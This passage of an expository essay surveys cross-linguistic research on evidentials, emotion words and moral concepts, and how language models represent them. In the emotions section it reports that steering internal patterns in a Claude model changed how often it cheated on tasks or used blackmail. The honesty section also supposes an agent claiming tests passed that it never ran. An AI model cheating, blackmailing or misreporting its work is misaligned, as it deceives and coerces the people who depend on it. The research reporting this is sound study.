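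Understanding the suffixes was harder still. The children heard a sentence ending in *-e* or *-tay* and had to decide whether the speaker had looked into a box or had only heard about its contents. They were right 61 percent of the time for *-e* and 52 percent for *-tay*, when guessing would give 50 percent. Korean adults made no mistakes. If children learned the concept of a source from the grammar, they should understand the grammar at least as early as the concept. These children could tell seeing from hearsay before they reliably understood the suffixes that mark the difference.

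Kandemirci, Theakston and colleagues (2023), in *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?*, compared 50 Turkish-speaking and 50 English-speaking children aged three or four. The children learned what was in a bag by looking, hearing it from the experimenter or working it out from a clue, and then said how they knew. The Turkish speakers scored 57.3 percent and the English speakers 60.8 percent, so again the evidential language gave no advantage.

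Other results from the same experiment give more support to an effect of language. Turkish children who used -DI more when retelling a story tended to be better at identifying their sources, although use of -mIş made no difference. Turkish speakers also did better on false-belief tests, which measure whether a child understands that people can believe something untrue, averaging 2.74 points out of 5 compared with 2.14 for the English speakers. The Turkish speakers' scores rose with their skill at identifying sources. Birsu Kandemirci and colleagues propose that evidentials train children to monitor sources, which then helps them reason about beliefs.

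One step in that chain is poorly supported, because the Turkish children were no better than the English speakers at monitoring sources. The measure of -DI may also reflect storytelling style, since some children told the story in a form that describes ongoing events and so had no occasion to use the suffix. Turkish also has a verb for thinking something mistakenly, which could help children understand false beliefs whether or not evidentials do. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding* proposes more narrowly that obligatory marking gives children a "mental tag" for how they learned something. When asked what they used to think was in a box, they could then remember the answer instead of reasoning about beliefs.

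Some studies of memory find differences between speakers of different languages. In *Anticipating disagreement enhances source memory in English- and Turkish-speaking preschool children*, 160 children recalled what they knew and how they knew it. Turkish speakers were better at recalling firsthand than secondhand sources at age three, while English speakers showed this difference only at four. Earlier experiments with adults also suggested that Turkish speakers give firsthand information more weight in memory, relative to hearsay and inference. But a larger gap between firsthand and secondhand sources need not mean better memory overall, because speakers who have to mark hearsay may pay less attention to it.

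People often make a more consequential error, believing they saw something they only imagined or inferred. In *Monitoring sources of event memories*, Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016) found that Turkish- and English-speaking adults both reported having seen events that they had only inferred from visible traces. The pattern of errors was the same in both groups, so the Turkish grammar that separates seeing from inferring did not protect its speakers.

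There is weak evidence that evidentials improve people's understanding of sources, and somewhat better evidence that they change how much weight people give each source. But all of these comparisons used Turkish or Korean, and Papafragou and colleagues acknowledge that a language with a more elaborate system, such as Tuyuca, might have a larger effect.

### Evidentials in language models

Karakaş and Şimşek also gave ten language models an expanded set of 200 sentences, half with reliable sources and half with unreliable ones. The models filled the gap in each sentence freely, filled it after being told to use the past tense, or chose between a -DI form and a -mIş form.

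The effects of source reliability on the models were weak, unstable or reversed. When Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 filled the gap freely, -DI made up 98.5 percent of its usable answers for reliable sources and 88.9 percent for unreliable ones. People's use of -DI shifted in the same direction, but Gemma had a much stronger overall preference for it. Another model, Orbita, used -DI more for unreliable sources in the free version and less in the other two. Many answers contained neither suffix, and one model produced no usable answers in either version that required it to supply a word.

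When the models had to choose between two forms, eight of the ten shifted in the same direction as people, but no model's shift was statistically significant after a correction for testing several models. Karakaş and Şimşek also scored a choice as correct if it paired -DI with a reliable source or -mIş with an unreliable one. The models scored at most 58 percent. People also get 58 percent when their answers are scored the same way, leaving out those with neither suffix, so a score this close to guessing does not by itself separate models from people. The model with the highest score, a Turkish version of Gemma 2, shifted by 16.0 percentage points between the two kinds of source, and people shifted by 15.9. The comparison is rough, because people supplied their own words and saw fewer sentences. It suggests that the clearest difference between people and models is how much the models' behavior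 changed with the prompt.

Most of the models were also small and open-weight. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and one was a variant of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for Turkish astrology. The results are therefore weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

### True sentences that misstate their source

Papafragou and colleagues showed Korean adults a video in which a puppet watched a friend take photographs and then reported this with *-tay*, as if it had only heard about it. The report was true, but the adults accepted such sentences only 15 percent of the time. They accepted the opposite mismatch, in which the puppet used *-e* to report an event it had only heard about, 70 percent of the time. Those who accepted it explained that the puppet could have trusted its friend.

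A test of an AI's honesty that checks only whether its statements are true would miss the first kind of error. Karakaş and Şimşek argue that many reliability problems in language models are about the status of a source. A model may base a claim on a document in the prompt, its training, an inference or nothing, and the wording can be the same in each case. Suppose an AI agent reports that a program passed its tests when it has only inferred this from the code. Even if the report is true, a user may wrongly believe that the agent ran the tests.

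Some languages make it easier than others for speakers to leave out how they know something. The English sentence "Ahmet saw Ali" does not indicate how the speaker knows. A system that translates it into Turkish usually has to choose a suffix, which can suggest evidence that the English writer never mentioned. In the other direction, translating *görmüş* as "saw" can turn a rumor into a flat assertion. Either translation can misrepresent the speaker's evidence even if it correctly describes what Ahmet did.

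Whether people would call such a sentence a lie may vary between societies, and an honest AI has to do more than name its sources. But three- and four-year-olds who speak Korean, Turkish or English can often say whether they saw something or heard about it, even though their languages differ in whether speakers must mark this. Instructing an AI to tell users how it knows something would therefore make sense in all three languages. The instruction would be needed more in English, because English grammar does not prompt speakers to mention the source.

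## Emotion words

Researchers compare emotions across languages using substitutes such as photographs of faces, stories or dictionaries, because they cannot show speakers of two languages the same feeling the way they can show them the same color chip. Much of the disagreement about emotion concepts is about how well these substitutes work.

The psychologist Paul Ekman is the best-known defender of the basic-emotion view. On this view, all humans share a small set of evolved emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each is also said to have its own facial expression, which people everywhere recognize. On this view, languages have words for anger because people feel it whether or not they have a word for it.

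Lisa Feldman Barrett, also a psychologist, argues that people construct emotions. In her view, evolution gave people feelings that vary in valence (how pleasant they are) and in activation, or arousal (how strongly they stir the body). People turn these feelings into anger or sadness by interpreting them with concepts they learn from others. Someone without the concept of sadness could still feel bad and tired, but would not experience this as sadness.

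In 1992 Anna Wierzbicka, who also denied that color is a universal concept, argued that happiness, fear and anger are "cultural artifacts of the English language", according to a summary in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Ifaluk*. In her view, describing all human emotion in these terms is as inappropriate as describing it in the words of Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll. She left open whether any emotions are universal and proposed to study the question with a small set of simpler meanings that every language, or nearly every one, can express.

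### Words without an English equivalent

The anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied the emotion words used on Ifaluk, an island with about 430 people at the time. In *Situation Based Emotion Frames and the Cultural Construction of Emotions*, she translates one of them, *song*, as "justified anger". People feel *song* when someone spreads false gossip about them or refuses a legitimate request. They also feel it when someone breaks a taboo, such as the one against walking upright in front of the men's house, even if nobody is worse off. An American might be angry at a rule that gets in the way, but Ifaluk speakers have another word, *ngush*, for the frustration of having to follow a valid rule.

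Lutz also argues that Ifaluk speakers define emotions by situations, while English speakers define them by what happens inside a person. In an American survey she cites, 72 percent of 50 people ticked "my blood pressure goes up" as a description of anger. Some of the contrast may come from how the evidence was gathered, because people in the survey were asked to describe their experiences of anger, which makes answers about the body more likely, while Lutz drew on definitions and everyday conversation.

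Another Ifaluk word is *fago*, which Lutz translates in *Unnatural Emotions* as compassion, love and sadness together and connects with need and caring for others. English speakers can probably recognize the feeling, since a parent whose sick child is far away may well feel all three at once. They are less used to putting these emotions in one category, because they usually think of love as pleasant and sadness as unpleasant.

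The anthropologist Robert Levy spent two years in Tahiti in the early 1960s. According to Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don't Have a Word for It?*, Tahitians felt the loss of people they loved but had no word for grief and described themselves as sick. Levy called this kind of gap "hypocognition". Barrett goes further and claims that Tahitians have "no concept" of sadness, in a passage quoted in swissmiss' *How Emotions Are Made* (2017). In situations that a Westerner would call sad, they feel ill, troubled, tired or unenthusiastic, and the broader word *pe'ape'a* covers all of these.

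Levy's observation shows that Tahitians lacked a ready word for sadness and explained their state as illness. The explanation could matter a good deal, since a person who feels sick may look for a cure rather than for company. But Tahitians may still have distinguished the tiredness that follows a death from the tiredness that follows a fever, for example in how long they expected it to last or what they thought would help. A researcher would have to test this before concluding that they had no concept of sadness.

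English also lacks words for some feelings that other languages name. The Baining of Papua New Guinea use *awumbuk* for the listlessness that hosts feel after overnight guests leave. English speakers easily understand this description, so the missing word suggests only that they seldom need to talk about the feeling.

### Matching faces and sorting faces

People in literate societies largely agreed on which emotion word fitted which facial expression, but they might have learned this from films and photographs. Ekman (1993) describes how he and Wallace Friesen therefore extended the work to the Fore, a preliterate people in New Guinea who had not seen such media.

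Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes two studies. In the first, from 1969, people chose an emotion word for each photograph of a face. Fore participants mostly gave the expected word for happy faces, but only 29 to 56 percent did so for the other emotions. In 1971 Ekman and Friesen used an easier task. Each adult heard a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and picked the matching face from three photographs, so guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time.

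| Emotion in the story | The two wrong faces | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Disgust, anger | 100% |
| Anger | Disgust, surprise | 87% |
| Sadness | Anger, disgust | 69% |
| Fear | Anger, happiness | 86% |
| Fear | Surprise, sadness | 28% |

Most scores were far above chance, and the difference between pleasant and unpleasant faces cannot explain all of them. Anger and disgust are both unpleasant, yet 87 percent picked the angry face. But the scores also depended on the alternatives. For the fear story, the score fell from 86 percent to 28 percent when the wrong faces showed surprise and sadness instead of anger and happiness.

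The stories also helped participants choose the expected face. Those for happiness, sadness, anger and fear named the emotion, and one version of the anger story added that the man was about to fight. A participant could pick the face of someone ready to fight without grouping together all the situations that English speakers call anger.

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) took away this help in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*. They tested 54 Himba, who herd goats and cattle in remote parts of Namibia, and 67 visitors to a Boston museum. Each participant received 36 photographs of six people posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral expression. Half the participants sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The others first heard words for the six expressions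 in their own language, with reminders as they sorted.

If faces alone are enough to reveal the basic emotions, free sorting should produce six groups. The Americans came close, though they put sad and disgusted faces together. The Himba grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed, fearful faces together, but mixed angry, sad and disgusted ones. To name their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.45 emotion words each, and the Himba used 0.81. The Himba more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something.

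When the Americans heard the emotion words, they separated the sad faces from the disgusted ones. The words made less difference to the Himba, who still formed clear groups only for smiling and wide-eyed faces. The Himba dialect of Herero has translations of all six English words, but its speakers did not connect them with the same faces as the Americans did. Maria Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Herero words could be recent borrowings that people seldom use, which may explain part of the difference.

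The method changes the result because the two tasks measure different abilities. Matching a face to a story shows that people can connect an expression with an idea the researcher supplies, and they can sometimes do it by ruling out the other faces. This can make their emotion categories look more like the researcher's than they are. Free sorting shows which differences people use without prompting. It can understate this similarity, because someone who can tell an angry face from a sad one may see no reason to put them in different piles. The Tzeltal speakers in the spatial experiments similarly preferred one strategy but could use another when a problem required it.

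Agreement about what a face expresses also depends on whether the expression was posed. Crivelli et al. (2017), in *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society*, showed Trobrianders, also from Papua New Guinea, five of Ekman's own photographs of spontaneous Fore expressions. In one study, 32 teenagers described the faces in their own words, and their answers matched Ekman's labels at most 16 percent of the time. Even when a separate group chose from a short list in a second study, their answers matched at most 38 percent of the time.

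Other studies support some universal recognition of emotions. Witkower et al. (2021) found that the Mayangna, an indigenous people of Nicaragua, often recognized sadness and anger from body posture, and recognized fear less often but still above chance. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that people in six countries linked 12 kinds of facial expression, including anger, fear and sadness, to close translations of the same emotion words. But people in these countries may have learned some of the links from shared media. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also found little evidence of universal recognition.

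The evidence is most consistent for valence. In Gendron et al. (2014), Himba listeners identified the emotions in sounds better than chance only when the wrong answers differed from the right one in valence. An earlier study in other Himba villages concluded that listeners there recognized the same emotions in such sounds as British listeners did, so the findings for the Himba are disputed.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

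A dictionary can show which emotions share a word without anyone having to pose or sort photographs. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) compared emotions on a much larger scale by studying colexification, the use of one word for two meanings. In Persian, *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language spoken in the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. If people tend to use one word for feelings they consider similar, Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

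The researchers took 24 emotion concepts from a database of 2,474 languages. They built a network for each of 20 language families, with a point for each concept. A line joined two concepts if languages in the family used one word for both, and it was stronger if more languages did so. They then used a program to find communities, groups of concepts linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. The communities differed greatly between families. The table also includes the example of surprise from *The Meaning of Emotion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019).

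| Emotion | Language family | Closely linked with |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Tai-Kadai (includes Thai) | Fear |
| Anxiety | Austroasiatic (includes Vietnamese) | Grief, regret |
| Anger | Nakh-Daghestanian (in the Caucasus) | Envy |
| Anger | Austronesian (includes Malay and Maori) | Hate, bad, proud |
| Surprise | Austronesian | Fear |
| Surprise | Tai-Kadai | Hope, want |

To measure these differences, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of grouping the same items. Let N be the number of possible pairs of concepts. One family groups A of these pairs together, the other groups B of them together, and S pairs are together in both. Then

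index = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

The term AB/N is the overlap expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose one family groups anger with envy, fear with anxiety, and grief with regret. A second family has the same groups, except that it puts anxiety with grief and regret and leaves fear alone. Six concepts make 15 pairs (N). The first family groups 3 of those pairs together (A), the second groups 4 (B), and 2 are grouped together in both (S). The index is (2 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.8), or about 0.44. Moving one concept out of six lowers the score by more than half, though a single move would matter less among 24 concepts.

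The average agreement across all pairs of families was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colors. Families with few recorded links can look more different than they are, so the researchers also examined only the pairs that agreed more than chance would predict. For emotions, 57 of the 190 pairs did, and their average was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for colors on the same basis.

Language families that are geographically closer had more similar emotion networks, with a correlation of −0.26 between distance and similarity. Distance accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in similarity, and the correlation doesn't show whether neighbors borrowed their patterns from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor.

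The researchers then looked for something all the families share. They asked 200 people online to rate the 24 emotions, and five neutral words such as "ordinary", on six dimensions. They used these ratings in a statistical model to predict which community each emotion belonged to. Leaving valence out of the model worsened its fit by 323.5 points on average, and leaving activation out worsened it by 208.8. Leaving out any of the other four dimensions, such as dominance or certainty, changed the fit by at most 36 points. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families for which the model worked, and activation in the other six.

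Part of this result probably comes from the study's design. The model had to separate the emotion communities from the neutral words, and almost any strong feeling differs from "ordinary" in valence and activation. The researchers also used one set of ratings for every family. Some Austronesian languages have one word for pity and love, which Jackson and colleagues take as a sign that speakers may see pity as more positive, or love as more negative, than other people do. Ratings from one group cannot capture that difference. Ifaluk is also Austronesian, so *fago* may fit the same pattern.

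Still, pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom fell into the same community in any language family, which agrees with most of the Himba results. Languages therefore share a tendency to group pleasant emotions separately from unpleasant ones, with some exceptions, rather than a common list of emotion words.

### Shared words and shared concepts

In *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, a commentary published with the study, Asifa Majid questioned one of its basic assumptions. According to Majid, the networks treat grief and regret as two universal concepts that Persian expresses with one word, *ænduh*. But *ænduh* may have a single broad meaning, just as a word for both green and blue may name one color category. If so, the network imposes an English distinction on Persian. Majid thought this would mean even more variation than the study found.

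Another of Majid's criticisms suggests that emotion words may vary less across languages than Jackson and colleagues found. Linguists often collect word lists by asking for translations from a widely spoken regional language. Neighboring languages can then look alike because linguists used the same translations, and approximate translations can make distant languages look more different than they are. Jackson and colleagues compared emotions with colors partly to rule out such problems. The comparison helps with errors that affect all word lists. But emotion words probably have more errors than color words, because a linguist can point to something green but not to regret.

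People may also use one word for two meanings for reasons other than similarity. *Coexpression and synexpression patterns across languages* lists two such reasons, how words extend their meanings over time and the need to stay informative. English "funny" means both humorous and odd, but someone who notices a funny smell is unlikely to think of humor. Common descent is a problem here too, because a combination of meanings that a whole language family inherited may reflect only what speakers thought long ago.

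Language families are also a crude unit for comparing cultures. Some include many languages spoken over a wide area, as the linguist William Croft pointed out in Scientific American's *Emotional Words Such as “Love” Mean Different Things in Different Languages*.

Despite these objections, there is good evidence that words dictionaries treat as equivalent often cover different ranges of feeling. The evidence about the concepts behind the words is weaker, and the evidence about the feelings themselves is weaker still. Majid notes that studies have found conflicting results on whether different ways of talking about emotions change how people experience them.

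### Emotions in language models

A language model that learns from many languages could learn one scheme for emotions or several. In 2023 Shreya Havaldar and colleagues found that multilingual models largely followed English emotion norms. They studied older models such as BERT, but newer models preserve more of the differences between languages.

In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) tested three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used an existing collection of personal accounts in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin and chose the 200 most common emotion terms in each language. For each term, they averaged the model's internal representation over up to 20 passages, then checked which terms had similar representations.

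English, French and Spanish are Indo-European languages, while Mandarin is Sino-Tibetan. In all three models, the English, French and Spanish terms matched Jackson's Indo-European network better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, than the Mandarin terms did. The models therefore reflected some of the differences between language families.

The word "frustrated" is a more detailed test. Earlier research found that English speakers associate frustration with anger, while French and Spanish speakers associate it with less forceful feelings such as sadness. In every model, the five English terms closest to "frustrated" included "angry". The closest Spanish terms included *desanimado* (discouraged) and *angustiado* (distressed), as expected. The French results are less clear than Jennifer Jane Ries and colleagues suggest, because *furieux* (furious) was among the five closest terms in all three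 models.

The models also represented emotions similarly across languages. After the researchers removed the general similarity between words of the same language, 61 to 81 percent of translation pairs in the models' middle layers fell into the same group of emotions, compared with 16 to 21 percent expected by chance. Before this correction, only 13 to 27 percent did. The models apparently encode both a shared arrangement of emotions and a strong signal for each word's language.

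Some preference for English remained. The researchers could recover valence more easily from the representations of French and Spanish terms when they used ratings of the English translations instead of ratings of the original words. This did not hold for Mandarin, and the French result is weak evidence because the French ratings did not come from native speakers.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied emotions in one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", and averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion to get a pattern for that emotion. The patterns varied most along a dimension that correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and second most along one that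 correlated with ratings of arousal (0.66).

These patterns affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model considered an activity, its preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess. The "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. Some patterns also changed how often the model cheated on tasks or used blackmail. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply the model feels anything.

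*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that such consistent patterns fit poorly with research showing that human brain activity during an emotion varies. Averaging over many stories also tends to produce one consistent pattern per word. The model may therefore have learned how people use emotion words rather than anything like human emotions.

The choice of categories limits what these studies can show about universals. The Anthropic study began with 171 English words. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that human data on emotion words in English and Chinese map onto features inside language models, but it used the same 26 categories for both languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found similar arrangements of emotions across several languages in Llama 3.1, using data that people had already sorted into named emotions. Such studies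 can find that a model represents sadness similarly in two languages, but they will not find a category like *fago* unless the researchers include it.

Valence and arousal, the dimensions that models and people seem to share most clearly, are too coarse for some purposes. An AI meant to care about people's wellbeing would need to distinguish an ashamed user from a grieving one, although both feel bad and may be equally subdued.

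## Words for good, harm, truth, knowledge and intention

People usually state goals for an AI in words such as "honest", "harmful" and "good". Most of the evidence about these words comes from linguists, who try to define them and look for equivalents in other languages, and from psychologists and anthropologists, who ask people in different societies to judge a case such as an accidental theft.

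### Semantic primes

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard hold that about 65 simple meanings have a word or fixed expression in every language. They call these meanings semantic primes and write them in capitals. The list includes GOOD, BAD, WANT, KNOW, THINK and TRUE. Wierzbicka denies that color and anger are universal concepts.

The proposal starts from an argument about definitions that *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* (Goddard, 1998) traces to Leibniz and other seventeenth-century philosophers. A definition explains a word only if it uses simpler words, and those need simpler words still. This cannot go on forever, so every language must have some words that nobody can define without going in a circle. Linguists look for these words by trying to paraphrase a word in simpler terms. If every attempt is circular, they treat the word as a candidate and look for equivalents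 in other languages.

The argument shows at most that each language has a core of undefinable words. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether these cores match. The list of proposed primes grew from 13 in 1972 to 30 in 1992 and nearly 60 by 1998, but researchers also dropped "imagine" and "world" because some languages have no equivalent. Some languages also lack equivalents for "sun", "hand" and "break".

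Wierzbicka and Goddard define more complex words entirely in primes. Wierzbicka's definition of "X lied to Y" comes to this:

- X said something to Y.
- X knew that this was not true.
- X wanted Y to think that it was true, and said it because of this.
- People think that doing this is bad.

If the theory is right, a translator could put these four lines into any language, including one with no word for lying. But in 1998 TRUE was still under consideration as a prime. Deborah Hill's 1987 thesis, summarized in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Semantic primes*, had already given a reason to doubt it. Using information from native speakers of 15 languages, Hill concluded that GOOD and BAD do not depend on any particular language, but a closer look at five of the languages suggested that "right" and "true" do. TRUE, the prime that matters most for honesty, later joined the list anyway, but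 it is one of the more doubtful primes.

Critics have used particular languages to challenge other primes. In Pitjantjatjara, an Australian language, the verb *kulini* covers thinking, listening and heeding, and one researcher concluded that the language cannot separate the three concepts. Goddard replied that *kulini* has three meanings, each with its own sentence pattern, much as English "see" means "understand" in "I see what you mean". In Swedish, speakers often use *tro* or *tycka* where English speakers use "think", so it is unclear which verb expresses THINK. Goddard and Susanna Karlsson argued that a third verb, *tänka*, expresses it, and that English "think" has uses beyond the prime, as in "she thinks that it will rain". They acknowledged that English had misled earlier researchers about this prime.

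Asifa Majid also asked whether the Persian word *ænduh* has one broad meaning or several narrower ones. Sentence patterns are a reasonable way to test this, because they come from the language itself and not from an English translation. Still, a theory that allows one word to express two primes is hard to refute with a word that covers both. A language with no expression for a prime is a more serious problem for the theory. Evans and Levinson reported that Guugu Yimithirr has no word or construction for IF, which is on the list of primes.

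The theory is about what every language can express. Goddard does not claim that people think in primes, as they would in Fodor's language of thought. Even if every language has a word for GOOD, speakers may disagree about almost everything they call good.

### Knowledge and luck

Experiments give some further support to the claim that KNOW is universal. Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a belief can meet this definition and still not be knowledge, because it is true only by luck. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clot that she has good reason to trust. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so the time it shows is correct. Her belief is true and justified, but many people would say she doesn't know the time.

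In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that the intuition that some justified true beliefs are not knowledge varied with cultural background. Three independent teams later failed to find the difference, and Stich's own later work with Machery and colleagues also counted against it. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found the intuition in all four countries. *The Gettier Intuition* (Machery, 2017) extended the comparison to 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, and again found broad agreement.

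The intuition depends on the story and on how researchers ask about it. John Turri and colleagues found no sign of the intuition with a story about a counterfeit object. *Registered Replication Report* describes a larger test based on theirs that did find the intuition, using three stories and 4,724 people in 19 regions.

Edouard Machery and colleagues suggest that the intuition may reflect an innate and universal way of thinking about knowledge. The results are better evidence of a shared concept than a dictionary is, though they don't show that it is innate. Two words can match in ordinary cases and differ in odd ones, and here people agreed about odd ones. They may still disagree about how much evidence knowledge requires, or whether hearsay is enough.

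### Intentions and excuses

People in industrialized societies usually judge an accident less harshly than a deliberate act. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether this holds elsewhere. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine.

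Each participant heard four stories, in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. The act was deliberate in some versions and accidental in others. The remaining versions did not mention intention but gave the character a reason for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation. The researchers grouped deliberate acts with those the character had a reason to commit as "high intent" and compared them with the rest.

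Across all the societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a rating one step more severe by about five. If half the participants would judge an accident that severely, about 83 percent would judge a deliberate act that way. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Among the societies, intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

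The results for single societies are fairly uncertain. Each society had about 32 participants, and each participant heard only one version of the theft story, so comparing the versions within one society means comparing roughly 16 people with another 16. With groups this small, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

In a second set of stories, the character hit someone but had a possible excuse. Virtually every society, including Yasawa, largely excused hitting someone in self-defense or to get a bucket needed to put out a fire. Mental illness, or mistaking a playful fight for a real one, greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but did not reduce it at all on Yasawa. No society excused an attacker who believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy.

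Yasawans therefore accepted the excuses that a bystander could see and rejected those that depended on the attacker's state of mind. Clark Barrett and colleagues mention reports of norms in the Pacific against speculating about other people's reasons, and Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey discussed such reports in 2008. In many Pacific societies, people say nobody can know what is in another person's mind. Anthropologists disagree about whether these statements express a belief about minds or a rule of etiquette. Rupert Stasch, who worked with the Korowai of West Papua, argued that the statements are about who has the authority to speak for whom.

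The evidence suggests that a missing concept doesn't explain the 2016 results. Barrett and others reported in 2013 that young children in several non-Western communities, including one on Yasawa, showed signs of understanding that people can have false beliefs. Etiquette against speculating about other people's thoughts can't fully explain the results either, because participants were told outright that an act was an accident. They may have understood this and given it little weight.

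### When a falsehood is a lie

In Wierzbicka's definition, a liar knows that the statement is untrue. Danziger (2010), in *On trying and lying*, reports that the Mopan Maya of Central America class a falsehood as a blameworthy lie whether or not the speaker knew it was false. By this standard, someone who sincerely passes on the wrong time for a bus has lied.

English-speaking philosophers disagree about lying too. Lying is traditionally defined as asserting what you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. But some liars do not expect to deceive anyone, such as a witness who denies what the whole court has just watched on video. Fallis's *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality* describes an alternative definition, proposed in 2009, that people lie if they say what they believe to be false while believing that a conversational rule against doing so applies. These definitions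 and the Mopan standard agree about a known falsehood told to deceive but disagree about the other three cases in the table.

| What the speaker says | Wierzbicka's definition | Fallis's 2009 definition | Mopan standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known falsehood, to deceive | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| A falsehood that the speaker believes | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| A known falsehood in court that nobody will believe | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
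| A truth that the speaker thinks is false, to deceive | Not a lie | Lie | Presumably not a lie |

Senft (2008) reports in *The Case* that the usual way of talking on the Trobriand Islands is *biga sopa*, a label that covers joking, lying and speech that nobody vouches for. The rule against saying false things may not be in force in *biga sopa*, so a false remark there might not be a lie under Fallis's definition.

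The Mopan could still distinguish an honest mistake from a deception, just as a Swahili-speaking midwife can distinguish the womb from the belly. But they also blame the person who made the mistake, so the difference lies in moral judgment as well as in the range of a word. A language model that repeats an error from its training data has made a mistake by Wierzbicka's definition and told a lie by the Mopan standard.

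### Shared values and shared weightings

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The researchers searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of such behavior. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

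Oliver Scott Curry went further in Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, saying, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The study is good evidence that these kinds of behavior are widely approved of, but it does not support this broader claim. Two societies can agree that people should respect possessions but disagree about whether land, songs or names can be possessions. They would then share a value but have different concepts of possession.

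People can also share both concepts and values but weigh the values differently. A simple equation separates these possibilities:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person condemns an act. Each x records whether the person sees a particular consideration in the case, which depends on their concepts. Each w is the weight they give to that consideration, positive if the consideration counts against the act and negative if it counts in favor. The number b measures how harsh the person is in general.

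Suppose a village headman awards a disputed field to his nephew, although another family has the better claim. Two villagers both see that he helped his kin and that he awarded the field unfairly, so both x values are 1. Both approve of helping kin and disapprove of unfairness, but the first gives helping kin a weight of −2 and unfairness a weight of 1, while the second gives them weights of −1 and 2. If b is 0, the first villager has a 27 percent chance of condemning the headman and the second has a 73 percent chance.

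The Yasawa results could mean that people there give intention almost no weight. Some weightings are similar across cultures, though. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) cites surveys based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, in which benevolence usually ranks highest and power lowest. Cultures differ more in how strongly they endorse unpopular values such as power than popular ones.

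There is much less evidence about harm, freedom and consent, none of which is a prime. Barrett and colleagues asked how badly each act affected its victim, and participants ranked the poisoning worst, then the theft, the blow and the broken food taboo. But the researchers had decided in advance which acts to call harm, so this doesn't show whether words for harm cover the same injuries in different languages. In a 1997 book, Wierzbicka argued that the words for freedom in Latin, English, Russian and Polish differ in meaning, but four related European languages are weak evidence about languages elsewhere. There seems to be no broad comparison of words for consent.

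A better test would use borderline cases, as the research on knowledge did. Researchers could ask people in many societies whether an insult harms a dead ancestor, or whether a patient has consented if the family agreed on the patient's behalf.

### Moral judgments in language models

A language model may give different moral advice depending on the language of the question. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that models emphasized different moral concerns in different languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared the answers of 19 models, in more than 100 languages, with 40 million human answers to dilemmas about whom to save. Most models did not match people's preferences closely, but they matched them about as well in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot.

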